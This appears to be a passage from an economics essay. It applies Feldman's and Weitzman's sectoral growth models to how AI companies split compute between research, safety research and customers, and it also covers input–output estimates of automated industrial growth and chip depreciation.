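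If managers push the final date back by a year every year, the switch to consumption moves back with it and consumers wait forever. With no final date and an η of zero, waiting another year always looks worthwhile as long as βk is larger than ρ. Weitzman rules this case out by assumption because his problem would then have no solution. But an η of zero fairly describes an investor who values the billionth dollar as much as the first. If compute really did have constant returns, such an investor would never have a reason to let the company pay out.

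### What could postpone the switch for AI

For an AI company, a natural end date for reinvestment would be when research has little left to achieve and the compute it uses can serve customers instead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses "the value of finishing" to mean what customers gain from reaching that point sooner. No company knows when it will get there, and several pressures could lead it to keep reinvesting for longer than its users would choose.

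One is competition. Suppose two companies start with equal compute and a βk of 1. The first reinvests half of its new compute and the second reinvests 90 per cent, and each splits its existing compute in the same proportions. At first, the second company serves users with a fifth as much compute as the first. After four years it has five times as much compute in total, so it can match the first company's service to users while using only 10 per cent of its compute to serve them. The first company may have chosen the better path for its customers, but it now has a much stronger competitor. If it expects this, it will raise its own share, and both may end up reinvesting more than either would alone.

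In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that competition would push up companies' research budgets. He expected a limit, because a company must serve customers to earn revenue and must keep training new models or it will soon lose those customers. He also thought that an industry with three or four firms would keep healthy profit margins. He may be right about profits, but that is no reason to think the firms would settle on the research share that a planner would choose for their users.

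A planner's path also requires chipmakers, power companies and investors to act consistently, and nobody coordinates them. Shell and Stiglitz (1967), in *The Allocation of Investment in a Dynamic Economy*, report Frank Hahn's finding that an economy with several kinds of capital goods may have more than one possible growth path, some of which never reach balanced growth. Biswas studied a two-sector open economy in which capital cannot move between sectors. If that economy starts with little capital in either sector, investors who go by immediate returns and expect today's prices to last allocate capital suboptimally.

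The supply of chipmaking equipment seems to be a current example of such short-sightedness. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, a 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that news of demand is slow to reach the far end of the supply chain. He reports that the optics maker Carl Zeiss has only recently accepted that it will need to make enough mirrors for 100 of the most advanced lithography machines a year by 2030. He thinks the economics justify more. In this case the lack of a planner leads to too little reinvestment, at least under the hardware reading, whereas competition between AI companies pushes their research shares up.

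Even within one company, management does not fully control how compute is divided between research and serving customers. Amodei explained that a company buys its compute a year or two ahead and has a target for how much will serve customers, but the actual amount depends on demand. Research gets less compute than planned if demand exceeds the forecast and more if it falls short, so a high research share can mean that the company overestimated demand.

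The risk of failure can shorten or lengthen customers' wait. If a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of failing for reasons unrelated to its research, its owners should add 0.10 to ρ. With an η of 2 and a βk of 0.25, that lowers the best share from 0.44 to 0.24, and customers get more service sooner. But if the main threat to a company is falling behind, it needs to reinvest to survive, so the risk of failure makes customers wait longer.

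Too much reinvestment can also bankrupt a company. In Amodei's example, a company commits to $1 trillion a year of compute because its revenue has been growing tenfold each year, and it goes bankrupt if revenue then reaches only $800 billion. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that a growth forecast wrong by just a year would be enough to cause this. Feldman's planners could not go bankrupt in this way, because the state owned the machine works and did not have to repay a lender on a fixed date.

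Dylan Patel expects AI companies to devote a falling share of compute to serving customers, even as each unit of it earns more. If each gigawatt earned $100 billion a year, a company with 20 gigawatts would give up $200 billion a year in revenue by moving a tenth of its compute from customers to training. He expects boards to accept this because they think better AI will be worth more. He also thinks a company might keep for itself a model six months ahead of anything it sells, for safety or regulatory reasons or to stay ahead of rivals. But customers pay less for a weaker model, which leaves the company less money for compute.

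In Patel's account, AI companies use so much compute to serve customers mainly to pay for a larger training fleet. This reverses Feldman's scheme, which put investment into machine-building so that people could eventually have more consumer goods, such as cloth.

Companies also capture only part of what their service is worth. Patel thinks that most of the value from AI models has so far gone to users. If a company captures a quarter of the value both now and later, it undervalues both in the same proportion, so its choice between serving users now and serving them later does not change. But users wait too long if the company expects to capture a larger fraction later, for instance because it hopes to have fewer competitors by then.

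### Production for its own sake

Feldman saw that his equations allowed the capital-goods sector to grow without adding to consumption. In *National Income and Its Growth* he wrote that such "production for its own sake" was conceivable under socialism only if it was temporary and meant to make consumption grow faster afterwards. He did not say how many years "temporary" meant, but in the two-phase solution the freeze on consumption should last (1/β) × ln[z*/z(0)] years. A government or company that freezes consumption for longer must either have different values or be pursuing something other than consumption.

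He also noticed that when the capital-goods sector expands, its additional workers need consumer goods. If total consumption stays flat, each worker must become more productive, wages must fall, or the country must have built up stocks beforehand. He thought that even a temporary cut in wages would be hard to bring about. Compute is different because chips need electricity and cooling, not consumer goods. An AI company could therefore expand its research for years without this particular pressure to produce more for consumers.

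People disagree about whether growth needs consumers at all. Some who doubt forecasts of explosive growth argue that factories ultimately produce for human customers, who will not want twice as many cars every month however cheap cars become. Others point out that automated factories on an uninhabited planet could keep building more factories without selling anything. On Earth, the owners might want the output for an arms race, or to remake the world according to an ideology or religion. The doubters reply that ordinary economic growth does not lead to these special scenarios.

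Feldman's equations support the view that growth is physically possible without rising consumption, since that is what happens at a reinvestment share of 1. But the doubters have a good point about money. An AI company buys its chips and power from other firms, whose workers and shareholders want to be able to spend what they earn, so somebody has to produce things for them to buy. This constraint would disappear only if the same owners controlled the whole chain from mines to data centres and needed hardly any human labour, or if a government paid for it all.

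### The case for serving users early

The two-phase solution assumes that consumption contributes nothing to production. This is false for an AI company because, as Amodei pointed out, a company without revenue could not raise money or sign contracts for more compute.

A company can do without customers for a while if investors fund it. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is close to a pure case of Feldman's first phase. When Sutskever spoke to Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, SSI had raised $3 billion and was concentrating on research, with no settled plan for making money. He argued that it had more compute for research than its size suggested, because larger companies use much of theirs to serve customers and also need engineers and salespeople for their products. He also argued that staying out of the market spared SSI the "rat race".

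But he said SSI might release something earlier than planned, because the research might take a long time and because it is valuable for people to see powerful AI in the world. Patel added that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them and corrected the failures they noticed.

If users help a company improve its models, serving them raises βk, so even a company that cared only about growth would want to serve them. With a βk of 1, a company that reinvests 90 per cent of its new compute grows by 90 per cent a year. If it reinvests 80 per cent and what it learns from the additional users raises βk to 1.2, it grows by 96 per cent. Patel did not estimate the size of this effect, and it probably shrinks once a company has millions of users.

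Slow adoption is another reason to start serving consumers early. In the turnpike solution, all new capital suddenly switches to consumers shortly before the end, and they use it immediately. But Amodei thought very powerful models might take a year or two, and conceivably five, to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue. If a model discovers a drug, for example, somebody still has to test it, get it approved and manufacture it. At a βk of 1 the final stage lasts only two years, so a company that waited for it could reach the end before most of its customers had learned to use its products. Customers can do some of this learning with weaker models, while the company is still putting most of its compute into research.

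## Whether capacity can be switched between uses

Consumers in Feldman's model have to wait partly because an installed machine can do only one job. A country with few lathes must therefore first use them to make more lathes. In *National Income and Its Growth*, Feldman noted that the capital a country starts with restricts planners less the further ahead they plan.

Suppose instead that every machine could do either job and switch between them freely. Planners could then reallocate the whole capital stock each year and choose any savings rate, s, immediately. The reinvestment share, λ, would no longer matter, because planners could move any machine installed in the wrong sector. Growth would be s × β, as in the one-sector model.

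In the earlier example, β is 0.25, the savings rate starts at 5 per cent and the best rate is 30 per cent. If total output is 100, people consume 95 at the start. The table compares how their consumption changes in the two cases.

| | Installed capital stays put | Planners can move all capital |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption at first | Stays at 95 for 8.4 years | Falls at once from 95 to 70 |
| Passes the level it would have reached at the old savings rate | After 10 years | After 5 years |
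| Makes up the accumulated loss | After 14 years | After 9 years |
| Level after 20 years, compared with the old savings rate | 86 per cent higher | 157 per cent higher |

Shiftable capital halves the time until consumption overtakes its old path, but consumption immediately falls by 26 per cent. With fixed capital, consumption stops growing for a while but never falls. A government that could freeze consumption but not cut it would gain little from being able to move its machines. For an AI company, a cut would mean higher prices or tighter usage limits for existing customers. At a β of 1, the cut would be just as deep, but service would overtake its old path after 1.2 years instead of 2.5.

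### Weitzman's shared input

Most economies are somewhere between these extremes. Weitzman pointed out that machine tools are nearly useless for baking bread, but that a railway can carry building materials as easily as sacks of flour. Feldman assigned capital to a sector according to what it supplied, so he counted a power station as part of the consumer-goods sector if its electricity ran the mills. If planners send the electricity to a machine works instead, the station becomes part of the capital-goods sector without any equipment being moved.

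Weitzman therefore added a third sector, which produces inputs that both of the others need, such as fuel, electricity, chemicals and freight transport. Each unit of capital goods requires aI units of the shared input, and each unit of consumer goods requires aC. With I for the output of capital goods and C for the output of consumer goods, the economy has three limits:

- I cannot exceed what the machine works can make.
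- C cannot exceed what the mills and bakeries can make.
- aI × I + aC × C cannot exceed the output of the shared sector.

Weitzman chose his units so that aC is also the fraction of the capital behind consumer goods that belongs to the shared sector. Suppose a bakery and its flour mill have capital worth 80 roubles, and the railways and power stations serving them have capital worth 20 roubles. The shared-input content of bread, aC, is then 0.2.

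Suppose planners want to invest more than the old government did. They can leave the shared input where it is, hold consumption flat and build up the machine works and the power stations together, as in Feldman's model. Or they can take fuel and freight away from the bakeries. The machine works then expand faster, because planners can put all new machines into them and none into power stations, but some of the ovens stand idle. For each rouble's worth of the shared input released, people have to give up five roubles' worth of bread.

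Weitzman's theorem gives the condition under which the planners should leave the shared input alone. It assumes that all capital is in use at the start. As before, z is the ratio of investment to consumption, z(0) is its starting value and z* is its best value. If savings start below the best rate, planners should not shift anything as long as

z(0) ≥ z* × aC^α, where α = β/(β − ρ)

When aC is small, the right-hand side is close to zero and the condition nearly always holds, because planners would have to give up a lot of bread for very little fuel. When aC is close to 1, the right-hand side is close to z*. The condition then almost always fails when savings are below the best rate, and planners should start shifting immediately.

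Weitzman thought that the consumer goods of a poor country, mainly food, clothing and housing, contained little of the shared input, but he did not measure this for any good. He concluded that Feldman's story may not be literally true but "probably makes a good parable". He supported his guess with an example in which planners should still not shift, given a starting savings rate of 5 per cent, a best rate of 30 per cent, a shared-input content of 0.5 and an η of 1.

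The example holds only narrowly, since a content above 0.53 would reverse its conclusion. It also requires an extremely impatient planner. An η of 1 and a best savings rate of 30 per cent are consistent only if ρ is 0.7 × β, which at a β of 0.25 means discounting consumption by 17.5 per cent a year. Weitzman acknowledged that η was the biggest unknown. The table applies his condition to other cases with the same best savings rate of 30 per cent and shows the content above which planners should shift.

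| Starting savings rate | η = 1 (ρ = 0.7β) | η = 2 (ρ = 0.4β) | η = 3 (ρ = 0.1β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 10 per cent | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 20 per cent | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The most patient planner (right-hand column), starting from a savings rate of 5 per cent, should take fuel and freight away from any consumer good whose fuel and freight content is above 0.15. Bread might fall below that figure, but a heated flat probably would not. The parable is therefore most reliable for governments that are impatient or already save nearly as much as they want to.

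With several consumer goods, the condition applies to each separately. Other things being equal, planners should take first from the goods with the highest content, such as electricity for households.

### Compute as the shared input

Compute is more like Weitzman's electricity than Feldman's looms. Nearly all the equipment an AI model uses to answer a user's question is chips, their power supply and the building that houses them, and a company can use all of these for experiments too. Equipment used only to serve customers, such as billing systems and sales offices, costs little by comparison. The shared-input content of AI services is therefore probably close to 1. This is an inference from what the services consist of, and a measured figure could be lower.

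The content of research matters as well. If research needed a lot of special equipment, a company could take chips away from its customers and still be unable to use them. Suppose that both contents are 0.9, with a β of 0.25, an η of 2 and the same savings rates of 5 and 30 per cent. Weitzman's solution then has four stages:

- All new capital goes into the special equipment for research, and the company moves shared capacity from customers to research as fast as that equipment allows. The savings rate reaches 26 per cent in eight months, while service to customers falls by 23 per cent. Without shifting, this would take nearly eight years.
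- The company adds shared capacity until the idle equipment for serving customers is back in use.
- Service to customers stays flat for about another eight months while the savings rate rises to 30 per cent.
- Research and service grow at the same rate.

As both contents approach 1, the first stage becomes almost instantaneous and the third disappears. This leaves the one-sector model, in which a company chooses how much of its compute to use for research.

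The best public evidence on whether companies can switch compute between uses is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale. In a passage that Gan quotes, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it can assign to customers, internal use, or research and the development of new models. It plans and assesses this compute as a total rather than by workload. This fits Amodei's account, in which research gets more compute than planned when customers use less than the company forecast.

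The pool took a lot of work to create. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent years building software that decides which workloads to run on which chips. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, in data centres belonging to several cloud providers. If all chips were equally good at everything, matching workloads to chips would bring no benefit, so some moves must lose more efficiency than others. A smaller company without such software would probably find it harder to switch its compute between uses.

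Compute can also move between companies. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX and gets most of its other compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI products. Forlini reports that Anthropic is concerned these suppliers could put their own needs first. Feldman's mills did not face this risk because nobody else had a use for their looms.

Even when compute can be switched to research, switching it can be expensive. Figures in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) imply that Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so moving a dollar's worth of compute to research could cost several dollars in sales. The loss would be smaller than this average suggests if the company first cut the uses that earned least, and taking compute from free users would cost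 it no immediate revenue.

Anthropic's contracts restrict it more than its hardware does. Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay for much of the compute it has ordered even if it doesn't use it, while many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. If they left, engineers could quickly switch the idle chips to research, but research would not bring in the money to pay for them.

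### Hardware that suits only one use

Anthropic also warns in its filing that its leased or dedicated infrastructure may no longer suit its needs if those needs change. Gan gives the example of compute that was built for training, after the training has ended. Companies list risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that any of Anthropic's compute is already unsuitable. But the company is taking on more of this risk. Forlini reports that it has begun leasing its own data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years.

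There are technical reasons to expect some specialisation. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a training site needs a very fast internal network. A group of chips answering users' questions can work mostly on its own, but users want replies quickly. Gan cites research finding that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, so the two must load the hardware differently. A training site can still answer questions, though its owner has paid for a network that this work hardly needs. Moving a large training run to scattered inference sites would be harder. Neither Gan nor Forlini gives a figure for how much capacity can serve only one of the two uses.

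Even a fairly large amount of specialised hardware would not make Feldman's model apply. In Weitzman's economy, a bakery needs ovens and fuel in fixed proportions, so taking away the fuel leaves the ovens idle. An inference-only chip, however, does the same job as a general-purpose chip when serving customers. If a third of the chips serving customers could do nothing else, a company could leave them where they are and move the other two thirds to research without idling any. Specialised chips would set a minimum level of service, but the company could still divide its other chips freely between service and research.

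Fast growth also makes old mistakes less important. Gan calculates that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If its physical compute grew as fast, a data centre that held 20 per cent of the total would hold about 1 per cent two years later. Unsuitable hardware would matter much more if purchases slowed or stopped.

Lenders seem to expect that other companies could use the hardware. Epoch AI describes a deal in which a specially created company borrows money to buy racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The racks are the lenders' security if Anthropic stops paying, but they would be poor security if no other company wanted them. However, the chip company Broadcom guarantees most of the financing, so many of the lenders may be relying on Broadcom more than on the racks' resale value.

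All this applies to the research reading of the model. Under the hardware reading, Feldman's assumption that capacity cannot be switched between uses is much closer to the truth, because machines that print circuits onto silicon cannot be used to answer users' questions.

### Safety research as a third use

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds safety research as a third use of a company's compute. This research makes models less likely to cause harm. It fits neither of Feldman's sectors because it doesn't serve customers or make models more capable. It increases the chance that people will be alive to enjoy later consumption. In the previous section's terms, it lowers the part of ρ that comes from the risk of losing everything.

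Gan asks whether a regulator who wants more safety research should take the compute from customers or from capability research. In the model, a company starts with 50 per cent of its compute on capability research, 5 per cent on safety research and 45 per cent on customers. Its compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that surpasses the top human experts, at which point capability research is finished. The probability that humans permanently lose control of AI along the way is 75 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results depend on that group's judgements and are not forecasts.

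Research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute. Halving research's share of compute therefore reduces its speed by only 29 per cent and, because total compute keeps growing, delays completion by about four months. The value of customers' services also rises with the square root of the compute they get, so taking away a given amount of compute loses more value when customers have less of it.

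Gan first allows customers to lose 11.5 per cent of the value of their services during the 18 months. If the company uses the same shares of compute throughout, it can then give safety research 14.8 per cent instead of 5 per cent, leaving customers with 35.2 per cent. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Gan then asks where a little more safety compute should come from.

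Taking safety compute from capability research gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes people to each dangerous level for longer. In the baseline, the extra learning reduces the danger over five times as much as the extra exposure increases it. A unit of safety compute therefore reduces the danger 25 per cent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

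But slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that the company will no longer need once research ends. How much they lose depends on whether that compute can serve them. Gan compares two cases. In the first, customers can use all of it, and their share rises to 95 per cent when research ends. In the second, they can use none of it, and their share can never exceed 45 per cent. The table gives the effect of a small increase in safety compute, in the model's own units.

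| Source of the extra safety compute | Reduction in danger | Cost to customers | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.3 | 39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers can use the freed compute | 4.1 | 66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if customers cannot use it | 4.1 | 37 | 0.111 |

If compute is fungible, the compute for safety should come from the customers' share rather than from research. Customers will later receive nearly all the research compute, so they lose a great deal from each month that research is delayed. If compute can't be switched, they will receive none of it and a month's delay sets them back only a month of better models, so slowing research is the less harmful way to make room for safety.

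Whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers' services improve on the day research finishes. The value of those services grows with the square root of the compute they receive, so it rises by 64 per cent if customers' share of compute goes from 35.2 to 95 per cent, but by only 13 per cent if their share goes to 45 per cent. Gan calculates that the two sources are equally good when the improvement is 34 per cent, which means a customer share of 63.5 per cent after research ends. Customers are the better source if their share ends up higher than that, and capability research is better if it ends up lower.

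Even if the chips are suitable, the freed compute might go unused because customers don't want that much more service. There is some evidence against this, since Anthropic states in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. But that was with a minority of its compute serving customers, and demand might not keep up if that share suddenly doubled.

### How easily the answer changes

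The threshold of 63.5 per cent is sensitive to several assumptions. In the cases below, a threshold above 95 per cent means that research should give up compute even if all its compute can later serve customers. A threshold below 45 per cent means that customers should give up compute even if none of research's compute can later serve them. This lower limit falls to 30 per cent in the case with a larger research share, because customers start with 30 per cent.

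| Assumption | Threshold (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5 |
| Research starts with 65 per cent of compute, not 50 | 97.4 |
| Research speed is proportional to compute, not to its square root | 41.1 |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2 |
| Customers give up 34.5 per cent of the value of their services, not 11.5 | 106.5 |
| Service value rises with the fourth root of compute | 239.9 |
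| Service value is proportional to compute | 36.5 |

The threshold depends less on other assumptions. It stays between about 60 and 64 per cent if the 18-month period shrinks to nine months or grows to 36, and rises only to about 66 per cent if the danger continues after research has finished. Changing the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 25 per cent does not affect it.

The available evidence suggests that the compute should come from research, at least at Anthropic. Gan finds that research is the better source in every case once its starting share exceeds 64 per cent, and calculates from the company's accounts that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and safety work, so the research share could still be below 64 per cent. Short-run estimates of how customers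 respond to prices also favour taking the compute from research, because they imply that the value of extra service falls much faster than the square-root assumption implies, though customers may respond more strongly once they have had time to adjust.

Gan also points out that Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and has had more demand than it could serve, so it apparently values research compute more than the sales it gives up. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which is worth less to society than to the company. Gan concludes that a regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would take safety compute from research before rationing customers further. The argument is reasonable, but the model has only one company. It represents rivals by a rule that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so it cannot be used to predict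 what they would do if the company slowed down.

Fungible compute also allows a regulator to change the shares over time. Safety knowledge gained early gives protection for longer, and customers lose less early on, when compute is scarcer and models are weaker. For fungible compute, the best plan Gan found with a single change of shares gives safety research 25.8 per cent of compute until the company is 30 per cent of the way to the final level of capability. The share then drops to 5 per cent, and the freed compute goes back to customers. Customers lose no more than they do under constant shares, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 52 per cent, compared with 58 per cent under constant shares.

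The plan would fail if chips had to stay where the company first put them. Even if safety research got no new chips, its share would take 14 months to fall from 25.8 to 5 per cent with compute doubling every six months, which is most of the 18-month period. Customers would be short of compute throughout.

How much compute a safety pledge provides also depends on whether it promises a share or a fixed amount. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. If that meant a fixed number of chips and the company's total compute doubled every year, those chips would make up just over 1 per cent of the total after four years.

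A promised share of compute is difficult to check when the compute can be switched between uses, because an inspector cannot tell from a building or a chip what it is used for. Cloud providers can distinguish training from inference, but safety research and capability research both involve training models and running experiments on them. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Even Anthropic's own estimate, that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety, relied on best-effort labels collected during a single week.

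## Chips, power and factories that build more of themselves

Feldman treated the capital-goods sector as a single industry that makes its own equipment, but in reality it consists of many industries that depend on one another. A chip factory needs a building, a power supply and lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the industries that supply these need equipment from other industries. Together they can reproduce themselves, although none could alone. How fast they can do so depends on how much each one needs from the rest.

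### From one ratio to a table of industries

Economists record these needs in input–output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* how the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

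A small example shows how such a table replaces the single ratio βk. Suppose the capital-goods sector has two industries, one that makes machines and one that builds power plants. Each needs both machines and power plants as equipment.

| Equipment needed to produce one unit a year | Machine industry | Power-plant industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 3 |
| Power plants | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The machine industry needs 1.5 units of equipment for each unit it makes in a year, so its output–capital ratio is 0.67. The power-plant industry's ratio is 0.29. Neither ratio is the growth rate, because each industry has to wait for the other's output.

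Now suppose the sector makes three units of machines and one unit of power plants a year. To do this it needs 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 machines and 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2 power plants. A year's output of each is half the existing stock, so if the sector keeps everything it makes, both stocks grow at 50 per cent a year and stay in the same proportions.

This is the maximum balanced growth rate, which the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate. If x is the list of outputs and B is the table of equipment, balanced growth at a rate g requires

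x = g × B × x

Multiplying the mix of three machines for every power plant by B doubles it, from (3, 1) to (6, 2). This mix is therefore an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue 2, and g is 1/2. No other mix of the two goods can grow in fixed proportions. A full calculation also subtracts the goods that industries use up, such as steel and electricity, and the equipment they must replace.

If building a power plant took six machines instead of three, the rate would fall from 50 to 40 per cent for both industries. Starting with the wrong proportions does more damage, but only temporarily. A country with six machines but only one power plant could produce at most two units a year in total, half as much as the balanced economy. It should build power plants first.

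### What US data imply

Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, also wrote *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which applies this calculation to US data on 398 industries. The series assumes that AI and robots can do all human work and that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods, so robots and data centres are capital goods like any others. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it hardly ever stops. A server with eight chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and does the mental work of more than a hundred people.

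The table shows how the maximum growth rate falls as the calculation includes more costs. In the first column, plants run around the clock except during maintenance. In the second, they never stop, which is a theoretical limit.

| Costs included | Around the clock, with maintenance | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and compute replace workers | 0.79 | 1.26 |
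| Mining and energy also become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment and buildings also take time to come into use | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output also goes to consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These rates compound continuously, so 0.59 means output grows by about 80 per cent in a year. The economy doubles in 14 months at 0.59 and in nine months at 0.95. If owners consume part of the output, doubling takes 2.2 years at the lower rate and 1.2 years at the higher one. The consumption row uses the same formula as Weitzman's best growth rate, and the published figures fit an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.10. Owners would then reinvest between 54 and 60 per cent of net output.

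An economy growing at its maximum rate would make very different things from today's.

| Industry | Share of US output now (per cent) | Share at maximum growth (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7 | 19.5 |
| Machinery | 1.1 | 17.1 |
| Primary metals | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Electronics | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Robots | – | 1.4 |
| Data centres | – | 0.5 |

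The tiny share for data centres depends on how much compute it takes to replace a worker. The series relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If compute requirements and robot costs are both ten times higher, the series finds that the around-the-clock growth rate, before mining costs and delays, falls from 0.79 to 0.46. That fall of more than 40 per cent is significant, although Binder writes in the later article that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly". Even so, an economy growing at 0.46 would double in a year and a half.

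Other estimates support the general size of the result. *The industrial explosion*, an earlier analysis, concludes that automated robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology. But these estimates all assume full automation, so their agreement is not evidence that it will happen.

Keeping production methods fixed probably makes the rates too low. Today's factories use expensive machinery to save on wages, which would make little sense if labour were nearly free. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the maximum rate for the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because industry has replaced workers with more equipment. A planner with cheap robots might therefore prefer an old-fashioned steel mill that uses many workers and little capital. If the planner can choose any existing or historical method, and can leave out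 offices, canteens and other things that factories have only because people work there, the central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less reliable because several adjustments rest on rough guesses about how far engineers could simplify equipment.

### Why the first doubling takes longest

The United States makes too few machines and metals to grow at these rates immediately. To find out how long the change would take, Binder modelled a planner who reallocates investment among 71 broader industries. The planner wants growth but may not let anyone's consumption fall below its present level.

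Machinery and metals expand first and double within months. Energy production grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less output to redirect, and because power stations need a lot of capital. The table shows how many years it takes to multiply energy output in the model if new equipment starts work at once.

| Energy output compared with today | Plants keep their present hours | Plants run around the clock |
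|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Realistic construction times raise the 2.4 years to about four.

Feldman found much of this with two sectors. He argued that the initial capital stock restricts a planner less as the plan gets longer, and here the second doubling takes less than two years in either column. He also wanted planners to run existing factories for more shifts before enlarging the capital-goods sector. In the model, running plants around the clock nearly halves the time to the first doubling.

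Binder's model has the same limit on useful saving as Feldman's, in which households could save more than the machine builders were able to turn into machines. In Binder's model, raising the savings rate from 30 to 50 per cent shortens the first doubling from 3.8 to 2.6 years, but a rate above about 70 per cent adds no speed because the capital-goods industries are already expanding as fast as they can. After a few years, people also have more to consume under higher savings rates than under lower ones, a crossover that took 24 years with Mahalanobis's figures for India.

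The transition model also relaxes Feldman's assumption that installed capital cannot be moved, by letting the planner demolish old buildings and equipment and reuse their parts. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but reusing them saves at most a few months, even if the planner recovers nearly everything. Most of this capital produces things people need, and much of the rest is housing or shops, which are of little use for making machines. Weitzman's planner gained more from movable capital because he was allowed to cut consumption.

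Feldman's model has only one kind of capital good, so it could not have shown that energy would be the slowest industry. This limitation matters for AI because a plan to double the number of chips is of limited use if doubling the number of power stations takes four years.

### Equipment that soon needs replacing

The basic growth rate, λ × βk, assumes that equipment lasts forever. If owners have to replace a fraction δ of all capital each year, growth is

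λ × βk − δ

In *National Income and Its Growth*, Feldman isolated the effect of obsolescence by assuming constant consumption. Growth is then zero, so λ must equal δ/βk. In a steady state, this is also the fraction of all capital that the capital-goods sector needs just to replace what becomes obsolete. The table gives this fraction for several replacement rates. Feldman tried the two higher values of βk.

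| Capital replaced each year | βk = 0.25 | βk = 0.485 | βk = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 40 per cent | 21 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 80 per cent | 41 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 33 per cent | Impossible | 69 per cent | 35 per cent |

In the impossible case, the capital-goods sector could not keep up with replacement even if it had all the country's capital. Feldman concluded that faster obsolescence is worthwhile only if the new equipment keeps raising productivity.

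AI chips are near the bottom of the table. Companies commonly spread a chip's cost over five years in their accounts, but *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026), an investor commentary from Advisor Perspectives, puts its productive life closer to three. In its example, the rent from a chip no longer covers the full cost of owning it by the fourth year, but the owner keeps it running because the rent still exceeds the cost of electricity and other operating expenses.

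So the three-year figure measures how long a chip remains a good investment, and the chip may keep working for longer. An owner with spare power and no way to buy new chips would keep the old ones, while an owner with a fixed power supply might replace them early to get more computation from the same electricity.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a mix of equipment in which semiconductors make up only about half of a data centre's capital. If the other half lasts 20 years, 19 per cent of the capital has to be replaced each year if chips last three years, and 12.5 per cent if they last five. At a βk of 0.485, and if the capital-goods sector's own equipment became obsolete equally fast, that sector would need 40 per cent of all capital with three-year chips, and 26 per cent with five-year chips, just to keep AI services constant.

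Rapid growth makes the cost of replacing old chips look small. Suppose factories make one million chips in the first year, two million in the second and four million in the third, and each chip lasts three years. When the first million retire, they are a seventh of the seven million in use, and replacing them takes an eighth of the eight million chips that the factories make next. If growth stopped, a third of all chips would need replacing every year, which would take the factories' whole output. A company that estimates its replacement costs during a boom could therefore badly underestimate the cost of maintaining its capacity afterwards.

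Investment can also swing sharply. Feldman expected that under capitalism a wave of re-equipment would push factories to full capacity and then leave them underused. He thought planners could avoid this by staggering replacement across industries. Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, finds similar swings in a growth model with two kinds of capital. Because AI hardware is short-lived, modest changes in total spending produce large swings in AI investment, while the stock of hardware changes little. After a disturbance, AI capacity in the model closes half the gap to its normal level in about seven quarters, whereas conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. The seven-quarter figure is the model's adjustment speed and doesn't measure how long chips last.

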